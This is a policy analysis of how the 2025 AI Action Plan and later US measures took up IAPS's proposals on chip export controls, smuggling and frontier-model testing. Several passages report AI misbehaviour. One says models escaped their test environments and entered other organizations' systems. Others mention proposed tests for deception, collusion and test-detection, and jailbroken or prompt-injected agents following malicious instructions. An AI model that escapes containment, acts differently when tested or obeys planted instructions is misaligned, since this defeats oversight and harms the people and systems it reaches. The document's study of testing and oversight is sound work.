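The Plan covers enforcement, but most of IAPS's specific tools are missing from it.

| What IAPS asked for | What the Plan contains | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Task force led by BIS, with intelligence, Justice, State and Homeland Security | Commerce effort with intelligence officials | Weaker form |
| NIST study of location verification | Commerce, OSTP and the National Security Council to "explore" its use | Weaker form |
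| Pilot registry of chips at BIS | Nothing | Absent |
| Rewards for reporting violations, paid from penalties | Nothing | Absent |
| Reports from cloud providers on Chinese customers | Nothing | Absent |
| Controls on the H20 and a review of consumer chips | Nothing | Absent; later policy contradicted the H20 request |
| Clear criteria for countries to gain easier access to chips | Nothing | Absent; the rule had already gone |

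The Commerce effort keeps the most important part of the task force, because better intelligence would help BIS decide where to look. The White House also wanted more checks on buyers in high-risk countries, especially those where BIS has no officer. But it did not name the Justice Department, which prosecutes smugglers, or mention chip design software theft, which IAPS wanted the task force to pursue.

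The AI Action Plan called for exploring the use of "new and existing" location verification features to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. In one respect this went further than IAPS, which had asked only for a study of whether location verification would work. But a commissioned study would end in a published result that Congress or a chipmaker could act on. The Plan set no deadline, so an agency could explore the idea indefinitely.

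Without a registry, it is also unclear what BIS should compare a location check with. A registry of each chip's buyer and expected location would let BIS spot chips that respond from the wrong country or have stopped responding.

The Plan goes further on chipmaking than the submission does. The United States and its allies restrict the machines that make advanced chips but leave many of their components uncontrolled, so China can buy the parts and try to build the machines itself. The White House told Commerce to develop controls on these components. It also wanted allies to adopt American controls and not sell China anything that American companies are barred from selling it. If allies refused, it suggested using secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology.

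The AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, gave a small group of allies, "Tier 1", almost unrestricted access to advanced chips and limited sales to most other countries. IAPS proposed clear criteria for joining Tier 1, so that countries could earn access by, for example, enforcing export controls better. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. Governments that wanted chips then had to negotiate individually with Washington, with no published standard to meet.

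On the day the Plan appeared, Trump ordered Commerce to set up the American AI Exports Program, which promotes sales abroad of "full-stack" packages of chips, models, software and applications. Groups of companies propose the packages, and federal agencies help them with finance and diplomacy. The Plan requires the deals to meet "U.S.-approved security requirements". Those requirements could include location checks or the protections against foreign hackers that IAPS wanted for data centers abroad, but the Plan specified neither.

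### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to be sold in China under the October 2023 export limits. It is about a seventh as fast as an H100 at calculation but reads its memory slightly faster, and memory speed is often the bottleneck when a model answers users. IAPS's concern about the H20 therefore follows from its argument about deployment.

The administration at first did what IAPS wanted. In April 2025, a month after the submission, it required licenses for the H20, which stopped sales. In mid-July, about a week before the Plan appeared, Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licenses. In August the company agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from H20 sales. In December 2025 Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, which calculates about six times as fast as the H20, in return for 25% of the revenue.

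The US government still allows H200 sales case by case, but Nvidia has stopped making them, according to Faisal. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. The government gave up the restriction IAPS had asked for, but the practical effect of that decision came to depend on Nvidia and Beijing.

### How many chips are smuggled

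IAPS researchers judged in 2023 that smuggling was still limited but could grow. In June 2025, one of them, Erich Grunewald, and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published their estimate.

The width of that range supports creating a registry, because nobody can count missing chips without a list of where they should be. Even the lowest figure is about five times the number of chips DeepSeek used to train V3. But the range is too wide to show whether smuggling is a minor problem or a major source of China's computing power.

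There is no longer any dispute that chips are being smuggled. Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of it. On 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced the H200 decision, the Justice Department said it had broken up a network accused of trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. A year later, Huang acknowledged to senators that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

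### The chip bills

Congress has taken up several measures the White House left out. On 20 May 2026, the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would create the kind of whistleblower program IAPS proposed.

The Chip Security Act would make location checks or similar safeguards mandatory. Eight members of the House introduced it in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. Commerce would have a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that an earlier draft excluded consumer hardware and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. Excluding consumer hardware means the bill would not cover the gaming chips IAPS wanted reviewed.

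The committee's version also does not guarantee that any chip will report its position, because Commerce could choose periodic inspections instead. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" visits could be announced in advance, which would give a buyer time to prepare. For example, the buyer might move chips back from another location before the inspector arrives.

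In July 2026 lawmakers moved to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains, Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The other two bills address gaps that location checks cannot close:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
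- The MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment from companies such as the Dutch ASML and give allies 150 days to align their own controls. ASML, which expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China, would need American permission to service restricted machines there.

The remote-access provision covers the same gap as IAPS's request for reports from cloud providers. The MATCH Act resembles the Plan's pressure on allies. But the Blackwell ban covers only chips well above the H20 in performance, so it would not restore the control IAPS asked for in 2025 unless Congress used its power over individual licenses.

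Nvidia, with White House support, helped defeat a similar measure in 2025. Its position weakened in November 2026, when Huang resigned over a reported affair with a woman whom US intelligence agencies suspect of spying for China, though China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) cautions that the facts are still unclear. His resignation lasted 11 days, but in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Statement on Jensen Huang's Resignation from NVIDIA* (2026), the committee's chairman used it to call for export control legislation in the defense bill.

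Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His approval was the last the negotiators needed, and House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills in the defense bill. Congress had not yet passed the defense bill, and Senator Jim Banks, who sponsors the AI Overwatch Act, was still urging the Senate to pass it, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

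Foster already plans a stricter bill for the new year, when Democrats take control of both houses. It would require a license to operate an advanced chip, and a system would verify the license before the chip could connect.

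## Testing frontier models and preparing for sudden threats

IAPS's third goal deals with dangerous abilities in models that American companies are about to release to the public. Chip controls and secure data centers do not address this problem. The institute wanted the government to discover such abilities early and decide in advance who would respond to them.

### From a test to a response

IAPS recommended that testing start at a center within NIST, provisionally called the US AI Center of Excellence. Developers would voluntarily give the center early access to their models, and it would test them and send back its findings. IAPS also wanted the White House to name one office as the developers' main contact for voluntary tests, so that companies would not have to deal with a "maze" of agencies.

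Some tests require classified knowledge, such as how to build a nuclear weapon. IAPS therefore suggested that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency in charge of the nuclear arsenal, develop the nuclear and radiological tests. The NSA would develop tests for cyberattack and defense, and the center would work with DHS and the health department on chemical and biological tests.

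IAPS wanted to keep the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the AI Safety Institute had set up in November 2024 to coordinate testing across departments. NIST and a partner would run the taskforce and assign lead agencies in advance to handle alarming test results. IAPS named the US Army Intelligence Center of Excellence as that partner, almost certainly by mistake. The army school shares the abbreviation USAICoE with the center IAPS was proposing.

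IAPS recommended that the White House set up the Rapid Emerging Assessment Council for Threats (REACT). The council would quickly bring together experts from government, industry and universities to assess sudden, unforeseen threats to national security or critical infrastructure. IAPS described REACT in a single sentence and did not specify who would belong to it, who could convene it or whether its members would hold security clearances.

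The reasoning behind this arrangement comes from an earlier IAPS paper, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024). The paper adapted a practice from cybersecurity, where someone who finds a software flaw reports it privately so that others can fix it before it becomes public. Under its proposal, developers or outside researchers would report a dangerous AI capability to a government coordinator, which would pass important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can reduce the danger. The paper found that no agency was clearly responsible for some of the newer risks, such as models that deceive people or act autonomously. In one of its two scenarios, a developer discovers before release that its model is good at cyberattacks, and the government helps use the same skill to protect critical infrastructure.

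By 2025 IAPS had dropped its call for mandatory reporting, an important part of this system. O'Brien and colleagues had wanted stronger reporting requirements because companies have several reasons not to tell the government what they find. A related IAPS memo, *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, had asked Congress to require developers of advanced models to report such test results to BIS. The 2025 submission asks only for voluntary testing and for NIST to collect views on how reporting should work. By then Trump had revoked the Biden order, which included a reporting requirement.

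### Wider tests and outside testers

IAPS wanted NIST's testing standards to cover more than hacking and weapons. It proposed testing whether AI agents collude with one another, whether a model deceives or schemes, and whether it can automate AI research, which could shorten the time the government has to prepare for the next model. It also wanted to know whether models can detect when they are being tested. That ability could undermine every other test, since a model might refuse to help with a weapon only when it detects a test.

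Independent researchers can find problems that developers and agencies miss, but companies often prohibit what a tester needs to do, such as getting a model to explain how to make a poison. A researcher who does this in good faith could lose access to the model or be sued. IAPS asked for federal guidance on programs that shield such researchers from liability and set out what they may test, which methods they may use and how they should report problems. NIST cannot grant immunity, so the protection would depend on companies adopting the guidance.

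### How dangerous were the models of 2025?

To support its case for testing, IAPS wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had both indicated that models due later in 2025 would likely be able to guide novices through known biological and chemical attacks.

The companies were more cautious in the statements that IAPS quoted in a footnote. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. That passage did not mention chemical weapons, and creating a pathogen is only one part of an attack. Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model might require ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards for models that could increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

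Both companies tightened their safeguards within months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. In one of its trials, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with access to Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. In July, OpenAI classified ChatGPT Agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

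IAPS was therefore right that the risk was growing quickly, but it overstated what the developers had predicted. Neither company later reported that its model could guide a novice through a whole attack. Writing a better plan is also much easier than carrying it out in a laboratory.

### What the Plan adopted

The White House adopted the start of the process, the testing itself, but little of what should happen after an alarming result.

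| What IAPS asked for | What the Plan contains | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A federal center that tests frontier models | CAISI leads national security evaluations with developers | Adopted |
| Classified tests by specialist agencies | CAISI works with agencies expert in weapons and cyber risks; no mention of classified tests | Weaker form |
| Tests for deception, collusion and automated AI research | Nothing | Absent |
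| Guidance that protects outside testers | A hackathon for academics | Absent |
| TRAINS, with lead agencies for alarming findings | Nothing | Absent |
| REACT | Updated incident response playbooks | Absent |
| Intelligence on adversaries' AI | Several agencies collect and share it | Adopted |

CAISI has the role IAPS intended for its proposed center. The Plan's "AI Centers of Excellence" for trying out AI tools resemble the hubs that IAPS separately proposed within existing agencies to help individual industries adopt AI. The Plan also involves existing agencies, with regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration supporting its centers.

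The playbooks are a poor substitute for REACT because they address a different problem. The White House wanted CISA's playbooks for handling cyber incidents to cover AI, and it wanted agencies' security chiefs to consult their AI officers and CAISI. These changes help when an AI system fails or someone attacks it. REACT would also have covered a model that works as intended but turns out to have an alarming new ability.

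In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed the incident response section because preparing for incidents makes the country more resilient without directly burdening innovation. The same is true of REACT, so the administration's dislike of regulation does not explain why it left the council out. In IAPS's reactions to the Plan, Christopher Covino asked for REACT again. He also proposed a group, like the existing one for cyberattacks, to coordinate the federal response to major AI incidents that affect several sectors.

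The intelligence measure is close to what IAPS wanted. It had asked the director of national intelligence to study rivals' talent, computing resources and leaders' intentions, and to report to two congressional committees as well as the White House. The Plan does not mention Congress, but it involves CAISI and the Energy Department, whose technical staff can help judge what a foreign model can do. Oliver Guest of IAPS called this work critical because DeepSeek had caught many policymakers off guard. Trump later issued NSPM-11, which told the intelligence agencies to give priority to foreign AI that threatens the United States and told the State Department to plan how to share the findings with allies.

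### CAISI's work and its weak foundations

IAPS researchers Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien were pleased that the Plan mentioned CAISI 17 times, because CAISI's survival had been uncertain until June 2025. But they pointed out that it had no basis in statute and needed adequate resources. Without a statute, a Commerce secretary can rename, redirect or close the office, and an executive order can't make it as permanent as a law could. In 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor, about an eighth of the estimated cost of training GPT-4.

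CAISI has nevertheless done some of the work IAPS wanted. In September 2025 it published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their task. CAISI belongs to an administration that promotes American AI, so its choice of tests deserves scrutiny, but that choice alone is unlikely to explain such large gaps.

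CAISI's work with American developers shows how voluntary testing can help. In 2025 it found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could combine to take control of the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024, under Biden, to share their models. According to EY, the Trump administration announced agreements with several more developers on 5 May 2026. TechYes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026) names them as Google, Microsoft and xAI. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the tests as focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. That focus leaves out most of the wider subjects IAPS had proposed.

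IAPS's other main criticism was that the Plan called for little transparency from American developers. Oscar Delaney was especially concerned about models that companies use internally before releasing them, because these may be more advanced than anything a rival country has. He suggested legally protecting employees who report imminent AI risks, as a bill before Congress would do.

### The NSA takes the lead on hacking tests

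Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 gave the government a second route for testing models. The order gives the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory license.

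CAISI had announced its agreements four weeks before the order. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) overlooks them when it calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before release. The order does, however, adopt IAPS's idea of classified cyber tests at the NSA, which the Plan had left vague.

The order also moves the lead away from CAISI, the center that IAPS wanted to coordinate all testing. It gives NIST's director only a consulting role and does not name CAISI, although Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the new assessments may build on CAISI's work. A developer may now have to deal with two sets of federal testers. The NSA selects models by their hacking ability, so the order would not cover a model that is mediocre at hacking but dangerously good at biology.

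The administration finished the framework around the deadline, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that AI agents had broken into companies weeks earlier.

### What REACT could have changed

Anthropic's Mythos model created a situation like the one O'Brien and colleagues had described two years earlier. The model was so good at finding software flaws that in April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations, which could use it to repair their own systems first. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) presents the June order as an attempt to strengthen the country's defenses after models like Mythos revealed "shocking" vulnerabilities.

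Trump canceled a 21 May signing of the order, which AI executives had planned to attend, because he disliked the text and did not want to endanger America's lead, Fortune (2026) reports. He signed a revised version on 2 June without a ceremony. The new text cut the voluntary review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The Wilson Center reported that by June the administration had also temporarily restricted foreigners' access to one American model.

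REACT could have met in April. Its experts might have estimated how soon attackers would have a model as capable as Mythos, identified the most exposed systems and recommended which organizations should get access first. The government instead left the selection of trusted partners to a framework it finished in August. The experts could also have advised on how long a thorough test takes and whether restricting foreigners would reduce the danger.

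But REACT would have had no authority to decide how much the government should ask of companies, the question that held up the order in May. It would probably have saved weeks on the technical questions but little time on that political one.

The closest thing to REACT so far is a planned reserve of outside experts. In July 2025, Cara Labrador of IAPS proposed a corps of AI specialists who already hold security clearances, because the government cannot wait months to hire and vet people in a crisis. In NSPM-11, the White House gave the federal personnel office 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve. The White House's *Fact Sheet* overstates this by presenting the memorandum as already establishing the reserve.

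Small Wars Journal (2026) calls the reserve "novel and untested" and lists the time needed for clearances among its practical problems. Labrador wanted to avoid this delay, but the memorandum does not require anyone to clear the experts in advance. Even a fully staffed reserve would need someone to decide when to call on it and what to ask, which would have been REACT's job.

### Does voluntary testing work?

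Critics object that voluntary testing depends on companies' goodwill. A developer can refuse a test, offer two days of access instead of 30, or ignore the results. It has the most reason to do so when a test threatens to delay a profitable release, which may also be when the test matters most. Outsiders are unlikely to notice. The White House had still not published its testing framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country should not rely on "institutional faith" when it could demand verifiable evidence.

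Supporters can reply that companies gain from cooperating, because they benefit from the government's secret knowledge and its testers find flaws, as they did in ChatGPT Agent. Voluntary tests also give officials the experience they would need to enforce a law. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, similarly says the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. Supporters can also point out that the president canceled the signing of a voluntary order, so he was very unlikely to accept a mandatory one.

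This is a good argument for starting with voluntary tests, but a weaker one for going no further. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed in 2026 that their models had reached outside their test environments. Some of the models entered other organizations' systems. A government test shortly before release can come too late to prevent such accidents, because they happen during the developer's own work.

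On 29 September Trump and executives from six companies signed an accord that does address this earlier stage. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

- monitoring of models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether this monitoring works
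- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

The first layer includes some of the wider subjects that IAPS wanted NIST to cover. But the auditors report to the company's own board, so the government may never learn what they find.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The signatories accept that laws may eventually make sense, but they do not specify what would have to happen first.
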